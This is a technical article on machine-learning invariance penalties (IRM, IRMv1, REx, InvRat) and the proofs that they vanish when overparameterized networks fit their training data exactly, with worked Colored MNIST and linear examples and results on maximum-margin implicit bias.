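# Vanishing invariance penalties when overparameterized networks memorize training data

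## Environments, invariance penalties and memorization

An invariance penalty is a term added to a machine-learning model's training loss to discourage the model from relying on features whose relation to the label changes from one data source to another. Researchers proposed several such penalties around 2019 and 2020, hoping to train models that would keep working on data unlike their training data. But a neural network with enough parameters can fit every training example perfectly, and when it does, the usual penalties are zero no matter which features it relies on.

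### Environments and features

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most cow pictures show green pasture and most camel pictures show desert, so the network can get a low training error by classifying landscapes. A network that does this fails on a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed similar failures in real recognition systems, which handled cows on Alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified cows on beaches.

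An *environment* is a source of training data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, or one country where photographers took pictures. The learner knows which environment each example came from. In the cow example, 80% of the cows in one country might stand on green pasture and 90% in another. The link between "green" and "cow" is strong in both countries but differs between them, which suggests that it may not hold elsewhere. Background is a *spurious feature* because its relation to the label changes between environments, while the animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same everywhere. Some papers use "domain" for environment, and *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) uses "stable feature" for invariant feature and "shortcut" for spurious feature.

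Ordinary training ignores where the examples came from. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) pools all $n$ examples and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D} \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big),$$

where $D$ is the pooled data, each example is an input $x$ with its label $y$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example.

Pooling discards the information that the cow example depends on. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the damage with a small numerical case. A cause $X_1$ produces the label, $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, and the label produces an effect, $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$. The noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both environments. The best coefficient from $X_2$ alone changes slightly,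 from 0.95 in the first environment to 0.98 in the second, so this relation is spurious. A regression on both variables puts a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second on $X_2$, and very little on $X_1$. ERM therefore yields a model that relies on the effect, and its error grows without limit across environments where interventions set $X_2$ to larger and larger values.

### Invariant risk minimization

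To use the environments, it helps to split the model in two. The *representation* $\Phi$ consists of the layers that compute features from the input, and the *classifier* $w$ is the final map from those features to a prediction, so that the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. Write $R^e$ for the model's expected loss in environment $e$. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once:

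$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

This is a two-level problem, because each constraint contains its own minimization. The outer level minimizes total loss, subject to the inner requirement that no environment could do better by replacing the shared classifier with its own while keeping the representation. If $\Phi$ keeps only the background, the best classifier treats green as fairly good evidence for a cow in the first country and as better evidence in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both and the constraints rule out this $\Phi$. A representation that discards everything can satisfy the constraints, but it predicts badly, so the outer minimization eliminates it.

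For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that inputs with the same features $\Phi(x)$ have the same average label in every environment. This equivalence holds for expected losses over the full distribution of each environment. In practice, a learner has a finite sample from each environment and uses the average loss on that sample instead.

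### Three penalties

Solving the two-level problem directly is too hard for a neural network, so practitioners add a penalty to the training loss instead. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between the shared classifier and each environment's best one. In their numerical case this distance jumps at exactly the representation that drops $X_2$, and it shrinks toward zero as the representation gives $X_2$ more and more weight, which is the opposite of what they wanted. They settled on a gradient. Their practical method, IRMv1, is

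$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction, and the classifier is a single number $w$, fixed at 1, that multiplies this output. The penalty measures how steeply each environment's loss would change if one scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. If the scale is already right for an environment, the gradient there is zero. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty against the loss. Other papers, including *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues), write the same penalty with the gradient over all the classifier's parameters.

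Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed two forms, and the simpler one penalizes the variance of the losses across the $m$ training environments:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The penalty measures how unequal the losses are. Minimizing it can mean making the model worse in its best environment, which Krueger and colleagues accept as the price of robustness. They also concede a weakness: if one environment simply has noisier labels, even an ideal invariant predictor has unequal losses there, and REx penalizes it anyway.

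InvRat comes from work on explaining text classifiers. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, wanted to select the words in a beer review that justify its score for smell, without also picking up remarks on taste, which tend to go along with the smell score. They treated data from different environments (brands of beer, for instance) as a test. Two predictors see the same selected words, but one of them also receives the environment as an input. If that extra input lowers the loss, the words do not have a fixed relation to the label. Applied to a general representation, the penalty is

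$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \min_{w_e} R^e(w_e \circ \Phi) \Big],$$

which measures how much loss each environment would save by having its own classifier $w_e$. This is IRM's constraint turned into an amount. REx imposes a different condition, equal losses. But all three penalties depend only on the training losses or their gradients. None of the formulas refers to what the features are.

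### Colored MNIST

Most experiments on these methods use Colored MNIST, a data set that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Finally they colored each image red or green to match its label, after the flips, with a reliability that depends on the environment. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. (Lin and colleagues use a variant with only the digits 0 and 1 and the same percentages.)

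A model that recognizes digits perfectly and ignores color scores 75% in every environment, while a model that uses only color averages about 85% in training and scores 10% at test. The flipped labels make the task hard because they leave color a better predictor than shape in both training environments, so even a model that detects both should follow color whenever they conflict. Without the flips, a model that recognizes digits perfectly would always be right, and using color would do little to improve training accuracy.

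The values below show what the penalties detect in two example classifiers. A color reader gives 85% probability to the label suggested by the image's color, which is the best single probability for the two training environments together. A digit reader gives 75% probability to the label suggested by the digit. The values assume unlimited data and use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

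| | Color reader | Digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Loss where color is 80% reliable | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| Loss where color is 90% reliable | 0.336 | 0.562 |
| IRMv1 penalty, summed over environments | 0.015 | 0 |
| REx penalty | 0.0075 | 0 |
| InvRat penalty, summed over environments | 0.020 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the test environment | 10% | 75% |

Every penalty is larger for the color reader than for the digit reader, as intended. The color reader still has the lower loss, so ERM favors it. The penalties are also small compared with the losses, so in IRMv1 $\lambda$ must exceed about 19 before the digit reader has the lower total.

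All of this assumes unlimited data. On new images from the two training environments, no model can average more than 85% accuracy, because neither color nor shape reveals which labels Arjovsky and colleagues flipped. On the training images, a model can exceed 85% by memorizing the labels of individual images.

### Networks that fit everything

A model is *overparameterized* when it has enough free parameters to fit the training data exactly. *Interpolation* means fitting every training example correctly. It is often called "memorization" when the fit includes noisy labels or incidental detail.

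Large networks can easily fit their training data exactly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing. Networks also fitted images of random noise, and on the much larger ImageNet, one fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories without retuning. When the researchers corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, so large networks should also be able to fit Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped.

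Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can express any labeling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For 10,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 23,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but the evidence that training finds such a fit is experimental.

Interpolation is not always harmful. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network fit the training set and also do well on new photographs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review the attempts to explain this and find that the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple models, still lacks a theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to its performance on new data. But "benign" in that debate refers to performance on new examples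 from the training distribution, and a network that classifies Colored MNIST digits by color also does well on those.

Invariance penalties can work well where memorization is impossible. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on data with deliberately strengthened shortcuts, such as inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They reversed each shortcut at test time. IRMv1 then beat ERM in all nine combinations of data set and shortcut type, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. They trained only a linear layer, with 768 weights per output, on top of a fixed language encoder, using tens of thousands of training examples. In the inserted-word experiments, they also corrupted 20% of the labels, far more than the layer could memorize, so the training losses stayed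 well above zero and could differ between environments.

When a network fits every label in every environment, its training loss is zero in each one. This leaves no differences in loss to compare across environments, which raises the question of what an invariance penalty then measures.

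## Why a perfect fit satisfies every invariance condition

Once a model fits every training example, the usual invariance penalties measure nothing about its features. Lin and colleagues proved this in 2022 for IRM's original constraint and for IRMv1, REx and InvRat. The proof takes a few lines, and its only assumption about the network is that it can fit the data.

### The premises and the proof

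Lin and colleagues assume that there are finitely many environments, each with finitely many examples. They also assume that the model has enough capacity for a single setting of its parameters to give zero loss in every environment, and that the loss is never negative, which is true of squared error and of cross-entropy for class labels.

Write $\hat R^e$ for the average loss on the training examples from environment $e$, to distinguish it from the expected loss $R^e$ over the environment's full distribution. The *zero-loss set* contains every model that fits all the training data:

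$$\Omega = \big\{(w, \Phi) : \hat R^e(w \circ \Phi) = 0 \;\text{ for every training environment } e\big\}.$$

The algebra doesn't require finite data, but finite data make the capacity assumption plausible. With unlimited Colored MNIST images, even a model that combined digit and color optimally would have expected losses of about 0.42 and 0.28 in the two training environments. On a finite sample, a large enough network can reach zero loss unless the same image occurs twice with different labels.

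Their Proposition 1 states that every member of $\Omega$ solves IRM. To see why, take any $(\bar w, \bar\Phi)$ in $\Omega$, keep the representation, and let environment $e$ replace the classifier with any other classifier $w'$. Since losses are never negative,

$$\hat R^e(w' \circ \bar\Phi) \;\ge\; 0 \;=\; \hat R^e(\bar w \circ \bar\Phi).$$

No replacement for $\bar w$ achieves a lower loss in environment $e$, so $\bar w$ is optimal there. The same is true in every other environment, so the model meets IRM's constraint. It also minimizes IRM's outer objective, because its losses sum to zero, the lowest possible value.

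Conversely, every solution of IRM lies in $\Omega$. Since $\Omega$ is not empty, the lowest achievable sum of losses is zero, and any solution must reach it. The losses are non-negative, so their sum is zero only if each loss is zero.

The proof makes no assumption about which features the network uses. In a training set of 50,000 Colored MNIST images, half from each training environment, color disagrees with the label on about 5,000 images from one environment and 2,500 from the other. A color network could predict from color and memorize these 7,500 exceptions. A digit network could predict from the digit and memorize the roughly 12,500 images with flipped labels. Both networks have zero training loss, so both solve IRM. On new images from the test environment, where the memorized exceptions no longer help, the color network is right 10% of the time and the digit network 75%.

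The color network can meet IRM's constraint, even though the constraint was designed to exclude it. A representation that outputs only the color violates the constraint, because red images have a different average label in each environment. But if the representation outputs the network's final answer, with the exceptions already corrected, then every training image with the answer 1 has the label 1 in both environments, so the averages are equal. The difference between the environments reappears only on new images, where the network has no exceptions to apply.

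### From the constraint to the penalties

Lin and colleagues extend the result to the three penalties in corollaries.

Corollary 1, which covers IRMv1, also assumes that the loss is differentiable. Suppose a model has zero loss in some environment, but its gradient with respect to the classifier is a nonzero vector $v$. A small step of size $t$ against the gradient would lower the loss by about $t\|v\|^2$, taking it below zero, which is impossible. The gradient must therefore be zero, and so must the penalty.

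When the loss is zero in every environment, its variance across environments is also zero, so the REx condition holds (Corollary 2). The InvRat condition holds because a classifier specific to one environment cannot lower a loss that is already zero (Corollary 3).

IRMv1 and InvRat are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that one gradient step of size $\eta$ from the shared classifier lowers an environment's empirical risk $\hat R^e$ by about $\eta \|\nabla_w \hat R^e\|^2$. IRMv1 thus measures the reduction from a first small step, while InvRat measures the reduction from switching to the environment's own best classifier.

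The argument extends to any penalty $J$ that is never negative and is zero whenever all the training losses are zero. For such a penalty, the full objective

$$\sum_e \hat R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda J(w, \Phi)$$

is zero everywhere in $\Omega$ and positive everywhere else. This is true for every $\lambda \ge 0$, so a heavier penalty does not change the set of solutions.

### What "degenerates to ERM" means

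Lin and colleagues conclude that IRM "degenerates to ERM" in the zero-loss set. More precisely, the two problems have the same solutions, because ERM's solutions are also the models with zero training loss.

Training with a penalty can still produce a different model from training without one. Losses are positive at the start of training, when the penalty is usually positive too and affects each update, so the two runs can enter $\Omega$ at different points. In their appendix, Lin and colleagues write that IRM will pick an arbitrary element of $\Omega$, but their proof shows only that the objective does not rank the elements. Which one a network learns also depends on the optimizer and the starting point.

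Some solutions are still good, since $\Omega$ contains the digit network as well as the color network. But IRM loses its guarantee, because a model can now solve the problem and still do arbitrarily badly in a new environment.

### With and without label noise

How much this disadvantages an invariant model depends on whether the labels are noisy. Suppose first that they are not, so an animal's shape always determines whether the label is "cow". A model that uses only shape then has zero loss in every environment, including those outside the training data. It belongs to $\Omega$ and ties with every model that memorizes. More varied data can help here, because each cow on a beach makes it harder to fit the data using the background.

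With label noise, a model that uses only invariant features cannot fit the training data, so it is not in $\Omega$. On Colored MNIST, the digit reader has a cross-entropy of 0.562 in each of the two training environments, for a total of about 1.125. A memorizer can have a total arbitrarily close to zero. A $\lambda$ above about 19 was enough to give the digit reader a lower total than the simple color reader, but no $\lambda$ is enough against a memorizer with zero loss, because the penalty that $\lambda$ multiplies is zero.

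The digit reader can even have the larger penalty. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero with unlimited data, but in a sample the share of flipped labels is almost never exactly 25%. With 25,000 images per environment, the share typically differs from 25% by about 0.3 percentage points, and the squared gradient averages about 0.000009 per environment. Lin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both set $\lambda$ to 10,000, and at that weight the penalty adds about 0.18 to the digit reader's total loss. With 5,000 images per environment, it adds about 0.9. Chance differences between the samples therefore increase an invariant model's penalty, while the penalty stays at zero for a model that has memorized the same samples.

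A network that fits noisy labels perfectly can still perform well in new environments. The digit network that memorizes its 12,500 exceptions is not strictly invariant, since it uses incidental details to recognize those images, but it can do as well as the digit reader on new images. At best, then, a network that fits noisy labels perfectly uses invariant features almost everywhere and keeps its memorized exceptions from affecting its other predictions.

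### Earlier hints

The inventors of IRM knew that large networks have many ways to reach zero training error, but they saw this as a reason to use invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues closed their 2019 paper with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Irma observes that training an overparameterized model tends to find the perfect fit with the smallest capacity, and that spurious features are often simpler to detect than the phenomenon of interest. She gives an example in which a cause $X_1$ produces the label $Y$ and the label produces an effect $X_2$:

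$$Y = 10^6\, X_1 \alpha_1, \qquad X_2 = 10^6\, e\, Y \alpha_2^\top.$$

The vectors $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ have length 1, and $e$ is 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other. There are $n$ examples, and the input $(X_1, X_2)$ has $2n$ values. Predicting $Y$ from the cause takes very large weights, while predicting it from the effect takes tiny ones. Eric infers that ordinary training would rely on the effect, but an invariance-based method should identify the regression from $X_1$ alone as invariant.

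By Proposition 1, the usual penalties would not help Eric here. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ have $n$ values each and the $X_1$ inputs are linearly independent. Then any weights on $X_2$ leave $n$ errors, one per example, and the $n$ weights on $X_1$ can correct all of them exactly. So for every choice of weights on $X_2$ there is a model with zero loss and zero penalty in both environments, and the objective does not favor the choice that ignores $X_2$. One more example would typically leave the invariant regression as the only perfect fit, but then ERM would find it too.

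Later in the dialogue, Eric says that if some available model has zero error in every environment, then zero training error is a sensible goal, although reaching invariance this way would take data from many environments. His remark fits the noise-free case well.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky's doctoral thesis (2019), came closer to the problem. He thought overparameterization was probably the main reason large models pick up spurious correlations, but he still expected invariance to help, at least when the spurious correlation takes less data to estimate than the real one. He also noted that the theory of IRM uses conditional expectations, which implicitly assume enough data in each environment, and he suggested adapting the theory to finite samples in future work. For robots that learn from human demonstrations, where an environment may contain a single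 example, he recommended looking for invariance across groups of environments to reduce overfitting to individual ones.

Proposition 1 covers the most direct adaptation, which replaces each expected loss with a sample average. *Malign Overfitting* (2022), a theoretical study of interpolation and invariance, credits previous works with the related observation that the IRMv1 penalty does not distinguish between zero-loss solutions.

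### Losses that only approach zero

Taken literally, the capacity assumption fails for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. A network with finite weights gives the true label a probability below 1, so its cross-entropy is always positive and $\Omega$ is empty. The *margin* of an example is the log-odds that the network gives to the true label, so a margin of 0 means a probability of 50% and a margin of 5 means 99.3%. *Malign Overfitting* notes that losses of this kind approach zero if and only if the margin grows without bound. The practical question is therefore how fast the penalties shrink as the fit improves.

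Lin and colleagues treat this case for REx in their Corollary 4. If every environment's loss is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R^1, \dots, \hat R^m) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} (\hat R^e)^2 \;\le\; \epsilon^2.$$

With two environments, the REx penalty is at most $\epsilon^2/4$, which occurs when one loss is $\epsilon$ and the other is zero. At a penalty weight of 10,000, the weighted maximum is $2{,}500\,\epsilon^2$, which exceeds the loss $\epsilon$ until $\epsilon$ falls below 0.0004. Even a small imbalance between the environments can therefore keep the penalty influential until late in training.

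A similar bound for IRMv1 follows from a standard fact about smooth functions. Suppose that when the classifier moves some distance, the gradient of $\hat R^e$ changes by at most $L$ times that distance. A step of $1/L$ times the gradient, taken downhill, then lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla_w \hat R^e\|^2/(2L)$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so

$$\|\nabla_w \hat R^e\|^2 \;\le\; 2L\,\hat R^e.$$

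For InvRat the bound is simpler, because an environment cannot save more than its whole loss.

These are only upper limits, and a case with two classes allows an exact calculation. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly, with the same margin $m$ on each. Its loss in each environment is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Multiplying all its outputs by $w$ turns this into $\ln(1 + e^{-wm})$, and differentiating at $w = 1$ gives the squared IRMv1 gradient

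$$\left(\frac{m}{1 + e^{m}}\right)^2.$$

This depends only on the margin, so it is the same for the color network and the digit network. The values for one environment are:

| Margin | Probability of true label | Loss | Squared IRMv1 gradient | Squared gradient × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.057 | 568 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

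A digit reader with unlimited data would have a total of 0.562 per environment, all of it loss. At a margin of 5, the memorizer's total is about 11, so the digit reader still does better on the objective. At a margin of 10, the memorizer's total is only about 0.002. The two totals are equal at a margin of about 6.8, where the memorizer gives the true label a probability of 99.9%. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 10,000 to a million moves this crossing point only to about 9.4, because the squared gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

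The penalty also stops discouraging larger margins much earlier than these totals suggest. As the margin grows from zero, the squared gradient rises until the margin is about 1.28, where the network gives the true label 78% probability, and then falls. A memorizer below this peak can reduce its penalty by becoming less confident, but past the peak, becoming more confident reduces both its penalty and its loss, so the penalty encourages a closer fit. This happens because IRMv1 penalizes any improvement that rescaling could bring, and a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs.

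The other two penalties behave differently in this example. The REx penalty is zero at every margin because the two environments have equal losses. So the memorizer has a lower total than the digit reader once its loss is below 0.562, which takes a margin of only 0.28.

With InvRat, each environment could scale up its own classifier without limit and bring its loss as close to zero as it likes. What it could save is thus its entire loss, and the objective becomes

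$$\sum_e \big[\hat R^e + \lambda (\hat R^e - 0)\big] = (1 + \lambda) \sum_e \hat R^e.$$

Among models that fit every example, this is the ERM objective multiplied by a constant. With $\lambda$ at 10,000, the digit reader has the lower total until the memorizer's margin reaches about 9.8. At every margin, however, the memorizer can lower its total by fitting the training data more closely.

### A linear case with six features

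Squared error, unlike cross-entropy, can be exactly zero, so the whole problem can appear even in a linear model. Zhou and colleagues analyzed data with three kinds of features. Invariant features determine the label through fixed weights, apart from some noise. Spurious features equal the label plus noise whose size depends on the environment. Random features are noise unrelated to the label, and Zhou and colleagues include many of them because they regard them as a direct consequence of overparameterization.

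The representation in the model is a mask that keeps or drops each feature, and the classifier is a linear function of the features that remain. The correct mask keeps only the invariant features. For IRM to find it, this mask must have a strictly lower objective than every other mask when each is paired with its best classifier. Let $d_{\text{inv}}$, $d_s$ and $d_r$ be the numbers of invariant, spurious and random features, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of examples in the two environments.

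- **Proposition 1:** if $d_{\text{inv}} + d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2$, the mask that keeps everything has an objective of zero, so the right mask cannot have a lower one.
- **Corollary 1:** if $d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2$, the mask that drops every invariant feature and keeps all the others also has an objective of zero.

A small example has two environments with two examples each, and every example has one invariant feature, one spurious feature and four random features. Fitting the four labels without the invariant feature means solving four linear equations in five unknown weights. This is possible whenever the four examples are linearly independent in the remaining five features, which is practically certain when the noise is continuous.

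The geometry shows why IRM's constraint does not prevent this. The first environment supplies two equations, which leave a three-dimensional family of weights that fit its examples perfectly. The second environment leaves another such family. In a five-dimensional space the two families meet along a line, and every classifier on that line is optimal for both environments at once. The IRMv1 gradient in environment $e$ is

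$$\nabla_v \hat R^e = -\frac{2}{n_e}\sum_{i} x_i\,(y_i - v^\top x_i),$$

where $v$ contains the weights. Every term contains an error $y_i - v^\top x_i$, and all of these are zero. In fact, the four random features would be enough without the spurious one, since four equations in four unknowns generally have a solution.

Suppose the classifier uses only the invariant feature, with a single slope and no constant term, and the true relation is $y = x + \text{noise}$. The examples $(x, y)$ are $(1,\ 1.5)$ and $(2,\ 1.5)$ in the first environment, and $(-1,\ -0.7)$ and $(2,\ 2.6)$ in the second. The best slope is 0.9 for the first environment and 1.18 for the second. The best shared slope is 1.04, which gives losses of 0.27 and 0.19 and a squared gradient of 0.49 in each environment. With $\lambda$ at 10,000, the losses and weighted penalties add up to about 9,800, compared with zero for a classifier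 that uses the spurious and random features together.

With so few examples, the penalty is higher for the invariant feature than for the others. Noise makes the invariant feature's relation to the label appear to change between environments, while the other features have enough free weights to hide any such change.

Both of Zhou and colleagues' results hold however the environments differ, which qualifies the usual advice about when IRM works. Grunenwald and colleagues, who were still using IRMv1's gradient penalty in late 2026, state that IRM's success depends on spurious correlations varying between environments while the task-relevant relations stay the same. In the six-feature example, IRM fails even when both conditions hold. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that enough sufficiently different environments guarantee invariance for linear models, but their theorem is about expected values.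 When a linear model has more features than there are examples, adding environments removes the perfect fits only if it also adds enough examples.

### Which penalties the argument covers

The argument applies to penalties that depend on how well the model, or a modified version of it, fits the training labels, but not to penalties that compare the features themselves.

| Method | What it examines | Value at zero training loss |
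|---|---|---|
| IRM's constraint | Whether any environment could do better with another classifier | Always satisfied |
| IRMv1 | Squared gradient of each loss with respect to the classifier | Zero |
| REx | Variance of the losses | Zero |
| InvRat | Loss that each environment would save with its own classifier | Zero |
| MMD, CORAL | Differences between environments in the distribution of features | Can be positive |
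| Label-conditional matching | The same differences, among examples with the same label | Can be positive |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the features across environments, and correlation alignment (CORAL) compares the features' covariances. Neither formula contains the loss, so zero loss doesn't guarantee a zero penalty. Suppose one hospital has a higher proportion of sick patients than another. A network with zero loss separates the sick from the healthy, so its outputs have different distributions in the two hospitals and the penalty is positive.

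But a penalty that remains positive is not necessarily useful. The network in the hospital example may be behaving correctly. Arjovsky and colleagues raise a similar objection with a numerical example in which the cause $X_1$ itself has a different variance in each environment, so matching distributions would discourage using it. Matching distributions can also fail to discourage the wrong feature. In both training environments of Colored MNIST, about half the images are red and half are green, so the distribution of color already matches.

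Matching feature distributions across environments among examples with the same label detects color, because color's link to the label differs between the two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, although it would fail if, for example, the distribution of the digits changed between environments. Memorization can also make the penalty vanish if it compares only the network's final outputs, because the distributions match perfectly when the network gives every training example of a class the same output. The penalty can stay positive only at a layer that still carries information beyond the memorized label.

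The argument also applies only to losses on the examples the model has fitted. On new images, the color network's error rate differs between the two training environments, so even the REx penalty would be positive.

Two other known failures of IRM do not depend on memorization, since both occur even with unlimited data. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) constructed nonlinear predictors that have a tiny penalty because they match the ideal invariant predictor on almost all the training data, but that behave like ERM's solution in environments far from the training ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the linear form used in IRMv1 differs from IRM's full definition and can fail to capture the intended invariance even on very simple problems.

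## Which perfectly fitting model gets learned

The penalty is zero for every model that fits the training data perfectly, so the training algorithm determines which of these models is learned. Several theorems describe the outcome for linear models, and most are discouraging. The usual algorithms can learn models that rely on spurious features, and under some conditions every algorithm that fits the data with a large enough margin learns such a model.

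### Implicit bias and maximum margin

An algorithm's *implicit bias* is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same objective value. Suppose a linear model is trained with squared error on one example, with input $(1, 3)$ and label 10. All weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 10$ fit it perfectly. The gradient is always a multiple of the input, so gradient descent that starts from zero can only move along the input's direction. It stops at $(1, 3)$, the shortest weight vector that fits. The second feature is three times as large as the first, and it supplies nine tenths of the prediction.

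In classification, let the labels be $-1$ and $1$, and let a linear classifier $w$ predict the sign of $w \cdot x$. The data are *separable* if some $w$ classifies every training example correctly. Since scaling up such a classifier always lowers its cross-entropy, its weights grow forever and only their direction settles. What matters then is

$$\min_i \; \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\|w\|},$$

the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. This is also called a margin, but unlike the margin in log-odds from the previous section, it does not grow with the weights. The *maximum-margin classifier* is the direction that makes this distance largest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) converges to this direction.

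This happens because the loss decays exponentially. If the weights have length $t$, an example at distance $s$ from the boundary has a loss of about $e^{-ts}$, so as $t$ grows, the nearest examples come to account for almost all of the total. If the nearest examples lie at distance 0.5 for one weight direction and 0.4 for another, their losses at $t = 50$ are about $e^{-25}$ and $e^{-20}$, which differ by a factor of almost 150.

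### IRMv1 has the same limit

This result is about ERM. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona, Shalit and Carmon asked which separating classifier IRMv1 selects, since the earlier proofs had shown only that its solutions coincide with those of ERM. Their Claim 1 concerns linear models that minimize

$$\hat R(w) + \lambda_1 \sum_e \Big(\tfrac{d}{dv}\,\hat R^e(v w)\Big|_{v=1}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \|w\|^2.$$

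The first term is the pooled loss and the second is the IRMv1 penalty. The third, L2 regularization, keeps the weights finite so that a minimizer exists.

The claim is that as $\lambda_2$ goes to zero, any direction to which the minimizers converge is a maximum-margin classifier of the pooled data. It assumes that the pooled data are separable and, for simplicity, that every environment has the same number $m$ of examples. The loss $\ell$ must be positive and must never increase with the margin. It must also decay exponentially, in the sense that $\ell((1-\epsilon)t)/\ell(t)$ grows without limit as $t$ does, for any $\epsilon > 0$, and its derivative must decay in the same sense. The logistic loss meets these conditions. The claim needs no assumption about how the data arose.

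The first step of the proof shows that the weights grow without limit as $\lambda_2$ goes to zero. Consider a weight vector of length $\lambda_2^{-1/4}$ along any separating direction. Its length goes to infinity as $\lambda_2$ goes to zero, so its loss and IRMv1 penalty vanish. Its regularization term is $\lambda_2 \cdot \lambda_2^{-1/2} = \lambda_2^{1/2}$, which vanishes too. The minimizers' objective value can be no larger, so their losses also go to zero, which is possible only if the length of their weights goes to infinity.

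The second step compares two directions of equal length $t$, one with margin $s_1$ and the other with a smaller margin $s_2$. In environment $e$, the gradient inside the IRMv1 penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i t s_i\, \ell'(t s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the distance of example $i$ from the boundary. On data that a model cannot separate, misclassified examples contribute terms of the opposite sign, and the penalty is zero when the two kinds balance. Here every term is negative, so nothing cancels and the nearest examples dominate. For the exponential loss $\ell(t) = e^{-t}$ and long enough weights, the penalty of the larger-margin direction is at most

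$$|E|\, m^2 \,(s_1/s_2)^2\, e^{-2t(s_1 - s_2)}$$

times that of the other, where $|E|$ is the number of environments. With two environments of 1,000 examples each and margins of 0.5 and 0.4, this factor drops below 1 once $t$ exceeds about 75. The larger-margin direction also has the lower loss once $t$ is large enough.

The last step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the minimizers converged to a direction whose margin is below the maximum. Nearby directions would also have smaller margins, so once the weight norm was large enough, weights of the same norm in the maximum-margin direction would have a lower loss, a lower penalty and the same regularization term. This contradicts the assumption that the original weights were minimizers.

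The limit does not depend on $\lambda_1$ or on which environment an example came from. Training with a heavier penalty still leads to the maximum-margin classifier that ERM finds.

Claim 1 describes the minimizers of a regularized objective, not the path of gradient descent. Wald and colleagues explain that the techniques used to prove the result for ERM do not apply to IRMv1, because its penalty is not convex. But the linear models they trained with unregularized IRMv1 came very close to the maximum-margin solution. The same was true of REx, and they expect a similar proof to work for it.

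### Why the maximum margin can favor spurious features

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain why a maximum-margin classifier often does not rely on the invariant feature, although in principle it could. In their model, each example has one invariant ("core") feature, one spurious feature, and many pure noise features. The core feature equals the label plus noise, while the spurious feature agrees with the label for a majority of the examples and disagrees for a minority.

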